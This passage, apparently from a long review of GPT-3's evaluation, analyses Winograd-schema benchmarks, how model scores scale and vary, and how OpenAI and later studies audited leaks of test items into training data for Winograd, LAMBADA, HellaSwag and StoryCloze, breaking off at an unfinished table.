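5. Words that often occur together do not settle it either. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so [fast/slow]" fails, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.
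6. Both sentences sound natural, and people understand them easily, ideally without noticing the ambiguity.

The example of the trophy that doesn't fit in the suitcase meets these conditions. To solve it, a reader has to know that an object doesn't fit when it is too large or its container is too small.

Simple rules fail on the twin sentences. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun picks the suitcase both times and is right once. Any rule that ignores the special word also gives both sentences the same answer, so it scores exactly 50%. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) explains that this seemed to rule out getting the answer from sentence structure alone.

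Meeting all six conditions at once is hard. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection in the summer of 2010, managed about three schemas an hour. One failed attempt reads "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]." Davis and Levesque's group rejected it because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book".

### Three test sets

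OpenAI tested GPT-3 on three sets of Winograd-style problems, and their scores are easy to confuse.

| Test set | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd (273 sentences) | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 |
| SuperGLUE version, validation set | 65.4 | 69.2 | 75.0 |
| SuperGLUE version, test set | – | – | 80.1 |
| Winogrande, development set | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 |

The "Winograd" score comes from the first 273 sentences of the original collection, which later grew to 285. Kocijan and colleagues cite one study in which people got 92.1% on schemas from this set, and another that reported 86.5%, though they could not establish its method. GPT-3's score was therefore close to human accuracy, and higher than the lower of these two figures.

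SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, includes a reworked set of schemas. GPT-3 saw a passage with the pronoun marked, under a heading that presented it as part of a final exam, and had to write out the referent rather than compare two candidates by partial evaluation. Its zero-shot score was 23 points lower on the validation set than on the 273 sentences, even though the two overlap heavily, so much of the gap probably comes from the format. The 80.1% score is better evidence in one respect, because the test set consists of schemas that the collection's creators had not previously released.

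Winogrande is a much larger set of about 44,000 sentences by crowd workers. Its developers removed items that simple classifiers could solve using RoBERTa's internal representations of the sentences. This adversarial filtering often discarded one twin and kept the other. By Kocijan and colleagues' count, 56% of the sentences in the filtered set have no twin, so they lack the protection that twins give. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the whole development set but only 71.5% on the sentences with twins, which implies about 84% on those without.

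Some Winogrande items are also poor. In one, the solver must choose whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square", although the sentence has already mentioned round tables and square tablecloths. *WinoWhat* discarded 82 of the 1,267 development items for faults such as bad grammar or an answer that follows from word association. The filter and the faulty items also affect the comparison between the two tests, so GPT-3's lower score on Winogrande does not prove that shortcuts inflated its Winograd score.

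### Scores by size

These are the accuracies of OpenAI's eight models, in per cent.

| Parameters | Winograd, zero-shot | Winograd, one-shot | Winograd, few-shot | Winogrande, zero-shot | Winogrande, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 66.3 | 63.4 | about 63 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| 350 million | 72.9 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 52.1 | 52.6 |
| 760 million | 74.7 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 58.7 | 59.1 |
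| 2.7 billion | 82.4 | 82.4 | 84.3 | 62.3 | 62.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 85.7 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| 13 billion | 87.9 | 86.1 | 82.4 | 67.9 | 70.0 |
| 175 billion | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 70.2 | 77.7 |

On Winograd, the 13-billion-parameter model got 240 of 273 sentences right zero-shot, or 87.9%. The largest model, more than 13 times its size, got one more right.

Demonstrations brought no clear gain. The largest model's three scores correspond to 241, 245 and 242 correct answers. For a score *p* on *n* items, the standard error is

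√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.883 × 0.117/273) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 points, which is more than the whole range of the three scores. Because the model answered the same sentences each time, it is fairer to look at how many answers changed, but this does not rescue the difference. Suppose that adding one demonstration changed only four answers, all from wrong to right. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, all four would still go the same way one time in eight. If more answers changed, a net gain of four would be weaker evidence still.

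Of all the model sizes, the 13-billion-parameter model's score changed the most: it got 15 fewer sentences right with seven demonstrations than with none. Brown and colleagues do not explain why.

On Winogrande, by contrast, demonstrations raised the largest model's score by 7.5 points, or about 95 items, which is too much to attribute to chance. Elazar and colleagues note that many Winogrande sentences are unnatural, such as one about buying a "steel property" and a "wooden property". Demonstrations may have helped partly by showing GPT-3 examples of this style.

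Researchers had already criticized the Winograd set for being small. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018), Trichelair, Emami and colleagues calculated that a program guessing at random has a 4% chance of scoring above 55%. If researchers try ten such programs, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will score that high. Kocijan and colleagues reply that 100 sentences are plenty, because the challenge only had to separate people, who score around 95%, from the programs of 2011, which scored little better than 50%. GPT-3's 241 correct answers are more than 12 standard errors above chance, so it was certainly not guessing, but the test is too small to rank models whose scores differ by a few sentences.

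### From the right pronoun to common sense

The argument that success requires common sense has three steps. First, only the special word differs between the twins, so a program that gets both right must be using that word. Second, the special word is not noticeably more common with one candidate than with the other, so counting how often words appear together does not help. Third, the program must use knowledge about the situation. In the councilmen example, it needs to know that officials who fear violence may refuse a permit, and that they are likely to refuse one to people who advocate violence.

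The second step fails for some of the schemas. In one, a storm brings a tree down through the roof of a house, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs, not trees, so readers can tell what "it" refers to without the rest of the story. To find such cases, Trichelair and colleagues showed three people only the two candidates and the clause containing the pronoun. All three strongly associated the clause with just one candidate in 37 of the 273 sentences, about 13.5%.

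These sentences were much easier for the models of the time. A version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters got 91.9% of them right by partial evaluation, but only 65.7% of the others. But their obvious associations can account for only a small part of GPT-3's score. It must have got at least 204 of the other 236 sentences right (86.4%), even if it got all 37 of these. People may have missed subtler associations that could also have helped it.

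A model might also choose a candidate for an irrelevant reason, such as a more common name. Trichelair and colleagues tested for this by swapping the candidates in the 131 sentences that still made sense after the swap. In one sentence, Emma does not pass the ball to Janie although "she" saw that "she" was open. The first "she" is Emma, but it becomes Janie when the names are swapped, and a model that relies on the situation described should change its answer to match.

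| GPT-2 version, partial evaluation | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the swap | Answers that changed as they should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million parameters | 59.5 | 52.7 | 48.9 |
| 774 million parameters | 67.9 | 61.8 | 63.4 |

The smaller model's accuracy fell almost to chance, and its answers changed about as often as random guesses would. The larger model also lost accuracy but was more consistent. This trend suggests that GPT-3 would have done better still, but two earlier models are weak evidence.

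### Scoring the twins together

The twins prevent a program that ignores the special word from beating chance, but it still gets half the sentences right. Elazar and colleagues therefore propose giving a point only if a model gets both twins right. Independent random guesses then score 25% on average, and a program that ignores the special word scores zero.

They applied this to RoBERTa-Large after fine-tuning it on Winogrande. On 136 Winograd pairs, it got 89.7% of the single sentences right but only 79.4% of the pairs. This looks like a large drop, but some drop is unavoidable. If *a* is the accuracy on single sentences and *s* the accuracy on pairs, then

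2*a* − 1 ≤ *s* ≤ *a*

For a given number of errors, the pair score is highest when the errors fall two to a pair and lowest when each error is in a different pair. RoBERTa's pair score is the lowest possible for its accuracy, since 2 × 0.897 − 1 is 0.794. Its 28 errors were in 28 different pairs, so in each of those pairs it chose the same candidate regardless of the special word. In the other 108 pairs, its choice changed with the special word.

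The same limits apply to GPT-3. Its 32 zero-shot errors fell in at least 16 and at most 32 pairs, so its pair score, the share of pairs in which it responded correctly to the special word, must lie between about 76% and 88%. Pair scoring makes its result less impressive but leaves it far above chance.

To look for shortcuts, Elazar and colleagues also gave RoBERTa incomplete sentences. In one version they deleted both candidates, leaving text such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other they kept only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". The model still received the two candidates as answer options. The table gives its accuracies in per cent.

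| What the model saw | Winograd, single sentences | Winograd, pairs | Winogrande, single sentences | Winogrande, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 89.7 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 58.5 |
| Candidates deleted | 60.7 | 40.4 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| Part with the pronoun only | 64.9 | 33.9 | 53.1 | 22.3 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

RoBERTa scored 40 points above chance on single Winograd sentences, and 15 points above chance when it saw only the part with the pronoun. It therefore got more than a third of its above-chance score without the rest of the sentence. That share is smaller than on HellaSwag, where Qwen 2.5 32B got nearly two thirds of its above-chance score without the context.

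Elazar and colleagues expect people to be unable to solve the damaged sentences, so they treat any success as a sign of shortcuts. This is too strict for the version without candidates. A person who reads "doesn't fit into because it is too large" and has to choose between a trophy and a suitcase can work out that the trophy was probably going into the suitcase. Some of the 60.7% may therefore reflect common sense. The model may also have memorized this example, which is famous and appears widely on the web.

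They mainly criticized fine-tuning. They argue that a training set can't cover every everyday fact, so a model should get its common sense elsewhere and use the training set only to learn the format. For example, one Winograd schema depends on knowing that steel is hard. A model could learn that from the Winogrande sentence about this property of steel, but it would learn nothing about styrofoam from the same sentence.

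Elazar and colleagues therefore also tested models without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the right candidate, hid the special word and had the model choose between two words for it, for example whether "the trophy is too" should end in "large" or "small". The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 57.6% of the Winograd pairs right, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but only 20.8% of the Winogrande pairs. Elazar and colleagues trust the Winogrande result more because they found fewer shortcuts there, and they conclude that the models performed at random. However, ALBERT got 58.7% of the single Winogrande sentences right, somewhat better than chance.

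GPT-3 fits their argument better than most of the models they criticise, because it was tested without changing its weights. They call its results "rather impressive" and agree with the GPT-3 paper's premise, but advise caution because some of the schemas were in its training data. Kocijan and colleagues also note that the analysis in *Back to Square One* does not cover the later successes of models trained without labelled examples.

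### Similar sentences in the training text

OpenAI found 132 of the schemas in GPT-3's training data. A copy of a schema usually contains the ambiguous pronoun but not the answer, so it helps the model less than one might expect. A different sentence about the same kind of event may help more.

In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) searched for both. They split each schema into its parts and looked for training sentences with the same two verb phrases in the same order, no more than ten words apart. They rated the matches with BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents. For "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", they found a training sentence about someone who couldn't lift an object "because it was so heavy". Unlike a copy of the schema, this sentence makes clear that the heavy thing is the one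 being lifted.

They compared accuracy on Winograd items with and without such a match, using two fine-tuned models.

| Model | With a match | Without a match |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.2% of 53 items | 69.5% of 220 items |
| RoBERTa | 91.7% of 252 items | 85.7% of 21 items |

Emami and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but the number of items is small. The standard error of BERT's ten-point difference is about seven points, and RoBERTa made only three errors on the items without a match. Two larger test sets provide better evidence, since both models also did better on matching items there. But the matching items may be easier, as the researchers acknowledge, because common events are both easier to understand and more likely to appear in training text.

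Exact copies did not seem to help. When Emami and colleagues counted only the closest matches, many of them verbatim copies, RoBERTa did 2.6 points worse on the matching items than on the rest. They suggest that the models rely more on similar sentences than on memorising the test.

Whether that counts as cheating depends on what common sense is. People also learn from experience that heavy things are hard to lift, and they use this knowledge in new cases. But if a model needs to have seen a nearly identical sentence, its knowledge may be too narrow for a new situation. RoBERTa's 86% on items without a match suggests that it often didn't need one, but this figure again comes from 21 items.

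### Reworded schemas

A model that understands a schema should also understand a paraphrase of it. *WinoWhat* (2025) tested this with 100 sentences from the Winograd set and 100 from Winogrande's test set, whose answers have never been public. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Winograd, original | Winograd, reworded | Winogrande, original | Winogrande, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
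| Llama 2 70B | 88 | 66 | 79 | 70 |
| Llama 1 65B | 91 | 68 | 79 | 69 |
| OPT 66B | 82 | 58 | 71 | 52 |
| Pythia 12B | 79 | 49 | 61 | 60 |

All four models lost more than 20 points on Winograd and less on Winogrande. We would expect this if they had partly memorised the Winograd sentences. But accuracy also fell on the private Winogrande items, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation.

The drop is hard to interpret because the scoring changed along with the wording. The researchers used partial evaluation for the originals. The paraphrases end with the candidate, so they scored those by the probability of the candidate itself, which favours common or short candidates. If the paraphrases had kept some words after the candidate, the researchers could have scored both versions the same way and isolated the effect of the wording.

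Other changes have also lowered models' scores. *WinoWhat* cites a 2020 study by Abdou and colleagues, which changed tense, gender or wording, and a 2024 study by Han and colleagues, which replaced the candidates with ones more closely associated with the wrong answer. Together, these results suggest that accuracy on the original sentences overstates how well models handle such problems in general. They are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable than the open models in the table.

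Errors in the tests themselves also matter when models are strong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised items from 15 popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguity. They found that these faults had hidden real failures, and that leading models still made mistakes on tasks as simple as elementary word problems. Checking the items is especially important for Winograd schemas, because people do not agree on every answer.

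### The "defeat" of the challenge

The challenge seemed hard for machines for several years. At its only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* reports that the software company Nuance offered a $25,000 prize for a system with near-human accuracy, but withdrew it in 2018 with no winner. In 2019, fine-tuned models scored above 90%.

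In "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", Kocijan and colleagues accept that machines have largely solved the problem as Levesque posed it. Two of them, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had developed the challenge with Levesque. They conclude that it was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense.

Several researchers had predicted this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would lead to clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Two months later Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan, the first author of the "defeat" paper, was a graduate student when he reached 72.5% in May 2019. Charles Ortiz suggested in 2013 that systems should also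 have to explain their answers, but the organisers decided against this because they had no clear way to mark explanations.

Kocijan and colleagues now think the mistake was to assume that machines must solve the problem as people do. People seem to use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, but a language model may find the answer using patterns learned from half a trillion words. A model might then resolve a pronoun as if it knew that large objects don't fit in small containers, but fail to use this fact when it plans how to pack a box.

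Their second reason is that the schemas cover too little. They draw on knowledge of space, physical objects and social life, but only one involves reasoning about what somebody knows of another person's beliefs, and none raises an ethical question. The pronoun also always refers to a noun in the text. In ordinary English it need not, as in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", where "they" means the staff, who have not been mentioned.

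The paper also cites two collections of correct and incorrect explanations for the schemas. Even when models found the right referent, they often could not pick the right explanation. This suggests that they lacked the knowledge the schemas were supposed to require, but it is not conclusive, because people understand many sentences without being able to explain how.

Kocijan and colleagues argue that a high score on a narrow multiple-choice test does not prove general common sense, and this holds however good the models become. They also claim that the models of the time lacked common sense, citing failures elsewhere, including GPT-3's failure on an example from a 1972 thesis on understanding stories. The evidence for this second claim comes from systems available by 2022, so it does not show what later models can do.

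As a replacement, they suggest tasks such as answering open questions about a long document or doing a new job from verbal instructions. These would test more of what people mean by common sense, but would lack the simple marking that made Winograd schemas attractive.

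## Whether GPT-3 had seen the test questions in training

A model that trained on a test item may recall the answer instead of working it out. Researchers knew of this problem by 2020. Trinh and Le, whose scoring method OpenAI used for Winograd, had found and removed a Common Crawl document that overlapped with one of their test sets. OpenAI tried to delete all such overlaps from GPT-3's training data, but some remained. Brown and colleagues then measured how much test material was left and whether GPT-3 did better on the affected items.

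### What a leaked item gives away

Contamination does not always reveal the answer, and the four tests differ in how much a leak would help.

LAMBADA is the most exposed to contamination, because a model trained on the novel a passage comes from has been trained to predict the tested word. For HellaSwag questions drawn from WikiHow, the source page contains the context and the true ending but none of the machine-written ones. Training on that page makes the true ending more probable, which directly helps the model when answers are chosen by likelihood.

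Copies of Winograd schemas usually lack the answer, although a page that discusses a schema may give it. StoryCloze is the least exposed. Even a copy of the original story would end differently from both options, so the training text could contain the right ending only if somebody had posted the test items.

### The filter and the bug

OpenAI's filter compared the training text with the development and test sets of every benchmark in the study. It ignored capitals and punctuation and had five steps:

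1. Find every run of 13 words that occurs both in a benchmark and in a training document.
2. Leave the run alone if it occurs in more than ten training documents.
3. Otherwise delete it, along with a window of 200 characters around it. This splits the document into pieces.
4. Discard any piece shorter than 200 characters.
5. Discard the whole document if it has broken into more than ten pieces.

The second step keeps common phrases and legal boilerplate in the training data, because the researchers wanted the model to learn them. At first they had deleted every document with even a single match, but this removed whole books unnecessarily. For example, a novel would be deleted if a Wikipedia article in a test set quoted one line of it.

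Because of a bug, the filter failed on long documents such as books. The researchers noticed this only during the later audit, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Training the largest model had taken about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or ten years on a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Several benchmarks, including the Children's Book Test, were almost entirely in the training text, so OpenAI left their scores out of the paper.

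Among the four tests, the filtering bug matters most for LAMBADA, because its passages come from novels and books made up 16% of GPT-3's training mix. Even a working filter could have missed some Winograd schemas. The filter looked for shared runs of 13 words, and the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase has only 12. It also ignored runs found in more than ten documents, and the best-known schemas may well appear in more than that.

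### The audit

After training, Brown and colleagues searched the training text again for runs of N words that also appeared in test items, this time choosing N for each test. They set N to the 5th percentile of the test's item lengths in words, with a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 13 for tests of ordinary language. An item is dirty if it shares any run of N words with a training document, and clean otherwise. The table gives GPT-3's few-shot accuracy on each group, in per cent.

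| Test | N | Dirty items | Dirty share | Accuracy, dirty | Accuracy, clean | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 13 | 2,209 of 5,153 | 42.9 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Winograd | 9 | 164 of 273 | 60.1 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| HellaSwag | 13 | 152 of 10,042 | 1.5 | 86.2 | 79.2 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| StoryCloze | 13 | 2 of 1,871 | 0.1 | 100 | 87.6 | 12.4 | – |

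The standard errors do not come from the paper but follow from its figures. If *D* and *C* are the accuracies on the dirty and clean items, and *n* with a subscript is the number of items in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(*D*(1 − *D*)/*n*_D + *C*(1 − *C*)/*n*_C)

For Winograd, this is √(0.902 × 0.098/164 + 0.862 × 0.138/109), or about 4.0 points.

On Winograd and LAMBADA, the difference in GPT-3's accuracy between dirty and clean items is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance. On HellaSwag, the difference is two and a half times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance, but only 152 items are dirty. GPT-3 got 131 of them right, about 11 more than it would have at its accuracy on the clean items, and this raised its overall score by only 0.1 points. StoryCloze has only two dirty items, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

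The counts are consistent with the bug. The filter seems to have worked on ordinary web pages, where most copies of HellaSwag and StoryCloze items would be, and failed on books, where the LAMBADA passages were.

Some of the dirty items were nevertheless absent from GPT-3's training text. OpenAI searched its whole collection of text, but GPT-3 was trained on only about 40% of the filtered Common Crawl documents and less than half of Books2, the larger of the two book collections. The difference in the table therefore probably understates the benefit of seeing an item in training.

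### Clean items against all items

Brown and colleagues mainly compared accuracy on the clean items with accuracy on all items. This makes the gap look smaller, because the full set includes the clean items. If *d* is the dirty share and *A* the accuracy on all items, then

*A* = *d* × *D* + (1 − *d*) × *C*

*A* − *C* = *d* × (*D* − *C*)

Winograd's 4.0-point difference therefore shrinks to 0.60 × 4.0 = 2.4 points, and HellaSwag's 7.0-point difference shrinks to 0.1 points, shown in OpenAI's table as a relative difference of 0% after rounding.

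*D* − *C* indicates whether GPT-3 did better on the items it might have seen, and *A* − *C* indicates how much those items raised its score. With a margin of two standard errors, the audit's results are consistent with scores that are too high by up to 0.2 points on HellaSwag, 1.2 on LAMBADA and 7 on Winograd. These limits assume that the clean items are as hard as the dirty ones and that GPT-3 had not seen the clean items.

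Contamination probably does not explain GPT-3's record on LAMBADA, because the model scored 18 points above the previous record on the clean passages alone. The Winograd set is too small to rule out a sizeable effect from contamination.

### How many Winograd schemas were in the training text

The main text of "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" says that the audit flagged 45% of the Winograd schemas, but the table in the appendix lists 164 of 273, or 60%. The paper does not explain the difference. When the researchers inspected the matches by hand, they confirmed that 132 schemas, or 48%, were in the training text.

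If the 132 confirmed schemas were all among the 164 in the table, about four in five matches were genuine. However, a genuine match does not mean that both versions of a schema were in the training data, because a page containing only one version will often cause both to be marked dirty.

The copies also had a different format from OpenAI's test items, and Brown and colleagues thought their effect on the scores small.

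There is no sign that leaks helped on the SuperGLUE version of the schemas. GPT-3 got 73.8% of the 42 dirty items right and 79.0% of the 62 clean ones. This 5.2-point difference has a standard error of 8.5 points, so it is weak evidence too. Winogrande had no dirty items.

### Misread figures

OpenAI classed 2,944 of the 5,153 passages in the LAMBADA test set (57%) as clean and the other 43% as dirty. A passage counted as dirty if it shared just 13 consecutive words with GPT-3's training text, so it need not have appeared there in full. Webson and colleagues, who developed T0, mistakenly write that by OpenAI's estimate 57% of the test set appeared in the training data.

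Leaked test passages can explain very little of the 32-point lead that GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model had over T0 on LAMBADA, though they have been cited as one likely reason for it. The largest GPT-3 model, which has the most capacity to memorise, scored only about one point higher on passages flagged as overlapping with its training data than on clean ones.

Webson and colleagues also state that GPT-3 trained on BookCorpus, the source of LAMBADA's passages, but Brown and colleagues give only the names "Books1" and "Books2" for the book datasets. Books1 has 12 billion tokens, enough to hold the 5,325 novels behind LAMBADA. At 90,000 words each, those novels would total roughly half a billion words.

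The audit offers some evidence that the training text did not contain a complete copy of these novels. If it had, and the filter had missed them, nearly every LAMBADA passage would have been dirty, but only 43% were. Either many of the novels were missing, or the filter removed passages from the shorter ones.

Others have misread the same table. *CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) gives "dirty rates" of 89.9% for PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and 100% for COPA. Those figures are GPT-3's accuracy on the dirty items, which made up 29% of PIQA and 3% of COPA. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) lists PIQA together with DROP, a reading test, at 89–93%, which is right only for DROP. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced Google's FLAN model, gives the correct figure for PIQA, 29%.

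### The case that the effect was small

Brown and colleagues concluded that contamination had little effect on most of their results. They flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks as possibly contaminated, but most scores hardly changed when they removed the flagged items. Scores on the benchmarks with the most flagged items did not tend to fall further than scores on the others.

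They also compared models of different sizes. On PIQA, GPT-3 scored 89.9% on the dirty items and 79.3% on the clean ones. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the researchers suspected that the dirty items were easier rather than memorised. They report that small models' shifts on the other benchmarks were not noticeably different from GPT-3's either.

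This argument is weaker for Winograd, where each gap has a standard error of about four points, so even a substantial difference between a large and a small model could go unnoticed. The argument also depends on small models gaining less from leaked items. Singh and colleagues later found this pattern in about half of the cases they studied, but on HellaSwag the larger versions of Meta's first Llama model appeared to gain less than the smaller ones, perhaps because they already did so well without help. Similar shifts at different model sizes therefore do not rule out an effect from leaked items.

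On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank format makes simple recall harder, because the answer no longer directly follows the rest of the sentence as it does in the novel. In the audit's version without blanks, GPT-3 scored 78.5% on the dirty passages and 77.2% on the clean ones. The 1.3-point difference has a standard error of 1.2, so there is no good evidence that removing the blank made recall easier.

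The same figures show that GPT-3 had not memorised the novels in full. It got more than a fifth of the dirty passages wrong even when the prompt had the same form as the original text.

The main weakness of comparing dirty and clean items is that they were not randomly assigned to the two groups. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 37.0 on the dirty items and 29.5 on the clean ones, even though every matching document contained only the passage, which the prompt supplied anyway, and not the questions or answers. The 7% of items that were clean probably came from a slightly different kind of text. If a test's clean items happen to be easier, the bias can instead hide a real benefit from memorisation. Brown and colleagues thought this unlikely because so many of the differences were close to zero. That is a good argument about the benchmarks as a whole, but easier clean items could still have hidden a benefit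 on an individual benchmark.

### What a 13-word match misses

Missed leaks distort the audit more than false positives do. A missed leak puts an item the model has seen in the clean group, which raises accuracy there and makes contamination look harmless. An item marked dirty only because it shares a stock phrase with the training data dilutes the dirty group, but the clean group remains a fair sample of unseen items.

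Matching runs of words does not find rephrased items, as *WinoWhat* points out. Emami and colleagues cite a study of image recognition in which near-duplicates in the training data had a significant effect on test scores, and removing them made the test harder. In text, a near-duplicate might be a retold story or a Winograd schema with different names. GPT-3's audit would count such an item as clean unless it still shared a long enough run of words with the training data.

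Singh and colleagues tested how the length of the matching run affects the result. They searched the training text of seven open models, four Llama 1 and three Pythia, for parts of 13 benchmarks, including HellaSwag. They judged each method by *A* − *C*, which they call the estimated performance gain. Requiring runs longer than 8 tokens, or ignoring text that appeared only once, missed items on which the models did better. They concluded that OpenAI's method and the similar one used for Google's PaLM were probably too strict about what counts as a match, which may be why both found little effect. GPT-3's 13-word threshold is stricter than a 13-token one, since many words consist of more than one token.

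For PaLM, an item counted as contaminated only if over 70% of its short word sequences appeared in the training text. According to Singh and colleagues, this applied to between 20% and 85% of the items on each of ten tests, including LAMBADA and Winograd. The largest PaLM model scored between 5.8 points lower and 3.5 points higher on the full tests than on the clean items alone. Leaks should not lower a score, so the lower full-test scores suggest that the clean items were sometimes easier, as Brown and colleagues had feared.

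Shorter runs also match ordinary phrases, so Singh and colleagues measured the fraction of an item's tokens that lay in matching runs. For each test and model, they chose the threshold at which the gain was most statistically significant. For HellaSwag and Llama 1, the threshold was about a quarter of the tokens. Choosing the threshold this way favours larger estimates, and some of the matching items may be easier because they describe common things in common words.

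OpenAI has not released GPT-3's training text, so outsiders cannot repeat the audit with shorter runs. *ConStat* (2024) proposes looking for contamination in a model's performance instead of its training data. A model that does much better on a benchmark than on comparable new or reworded items has probably gained from something peculiar to the benchmark.

### HellaSwag in later training data

Of the four tests, HellaSwag has received the most attention in later contamination studies, and the results vary enormously.

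Webson and colleagues searched C4, the collection of web pages used to train T0's underlying model, for exact matches of 16 tokens. They found matches for 912 of 10,000 HellaSwag items, but for only 15 of 5,153 LAMBADA passages and none of the 1,767 Winogrande items. The LAMBADA figure is low partly because C4 has no separate book collection. If they searched for the official, lowercased text, they would also have missed copies with normal capitalization.

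*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model, counted a test item as contaminated if over 80% of its tokens lay in passages that matched the training text, allowing up to four mismatched tokens per match. This method flagged 848 HellaSwag items. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched the web for the test items instead of using Meta's training text and found nearly the same share, 8.3%. Under both methods, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored about seven points higher on the contaminated items.

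*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) followed most of the advice from Singh and colleagues and used runs of 8 tokens. The table compares the results for HellaSwag. Its last column gives the model's score on all items minus its score on the clean items, in points.

| Training text | What makes an item dirty | Dirty items (%) | All minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | any run of 13 words | 1.5 | 0.1 |
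| FLAN | same method as GPT-3 | 34.5 | −0.2 |
| C4 | a run of 16 tokens | 9.1 | – |
| Llama 2 | over 80% of tokens in matches | 8.4 | about 0.6 |
| Llama 3 | enough tokens in 8-token runs | 85 | 14.3 to 14.8 |

FLAN's figures show that having test items in the training text does not always raise a model's score. Over a third of the items were dirty, but the model scored only 28.5%, close to chance, and did no better on the dirty items than on the rest. Far fewer items were dirty for GPT-3 by the same method, probably because OpenAI's filter had removed most matching web pages and because FLAN's training text was almost five times as large.

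If the gain estimated for Llama 3 also applied to GPT-3, GPT-3's HellaSwag score would fall from 79% to about 65%. Singh and colleagues had already estimated a gain of at least ten points for the largest Llama 1 model. But they doubted whether all the matches were true contamination, because HellaSwag scores depend on the probability of the words in the ending. Any training text that shares a phrase with the right ending can make that ending more probable, even if the text is unrelated to the test item.

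Another possible explanation is that HellaSwag items come from two sources. WikiHow articles are on the web, whereas annotators wrote the ActivityNet captions for a research dataset. If a method flagged all the WikiHow items and half of the ActivityNet items, it would flag 84% of the validation set, and the clean group would contain only ActivityNet items, which are harder for recent models.

RoBERTa's leaderboard scores, 74.6% on ActivityNet and 90.9% on WikiHow, give an idea of how much this could matter. Since 32.3% of the validation items come from ActivityNet, its apparent gain would be

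0.323 × 74.6 + 0.677 × 90.9 − 74.6 ≈ 11 points

The same calculation gives about 5 points for GPT-4's base model. The mix of sources could thus account for between a third and three quarters of the gain estimated for Llama 3, unless these models did better on WikiHow because they had trained on it.

GPT-3 may have seen some of the test questions in training. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, reports that early in training its model was well behind others on HellaSwag and LAMBADA. It examines the sources of the two tests and suggests that some rivals, such as EuroLLM, had an artificial advantage on LAMBADA because they had trained on the book collection behind it. For HellaSwag, it calculates separate scores for WikiHow and ActivityNet. It also finds that some filters meant to select high-quality text increase the proportion of leaked test items. OpenAI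 had used such a filter on Common Crawl, favouring pages that resembled its curated collections, but it searched for test items afterwards.

Different ways of measuring overlap can lead to opposite conclusions. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) looked for the longest text that each test item shared with the training data, and found little overlap for HellaSwag or Winogrande. A single long match is better evidence of a copied item than many short ones, but a search for either would miss a paraphrase.

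Flaws in HellaSwag's items could also explain high scores, even if no test questions leaked into training. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) emphasise these flaws in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, the revised version of their audit.

### Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can separate the effect of having seen test questions from the effect of their difficulty by changing a model's training data and testing it on the same questions. *DataComp-LM* (2024) did this for HellaSwag. Its developers searched their training data for pages that contained a question and at least one of its answer options, deleted the matching text, and trained a new 7-billion-parameter model. The new model scored no lower than the original, which had scored 77.9%.

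An experiment by Google's Gemini team had the opposite result. Singh and colleagues report that the team further trained two finished models on websites that contained extracts from HellaSwag. The smaller model, Gemini Pro, gained 4.9 points and the larger, Gemini Ultra, gained 8.2.

The two experiments need not conflict, because Google's models were trained on the relevant text in concentrated form at the very end, while the overlaps in the DataComp-LM experiment were scattered through a huge collection. GPT-3's exposure was mostly scattered too, though its training covered Books1 about twice.

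## What the examples in the prompt added, and whether others could repeat the scores

A score may misstate an ability for reasons other than leaked test items. GPT-3's scores also depended on what OpenAI put in the prompt and how it turned probabilities into answers. Demonstrations in the prompt were the main novelty of 2020, but they had almost no effect on two of the four tests.

| Test | Demonstrations (K) | Change with one (points) | Change with K (points) | Zero-shot errors removed by K (%) |
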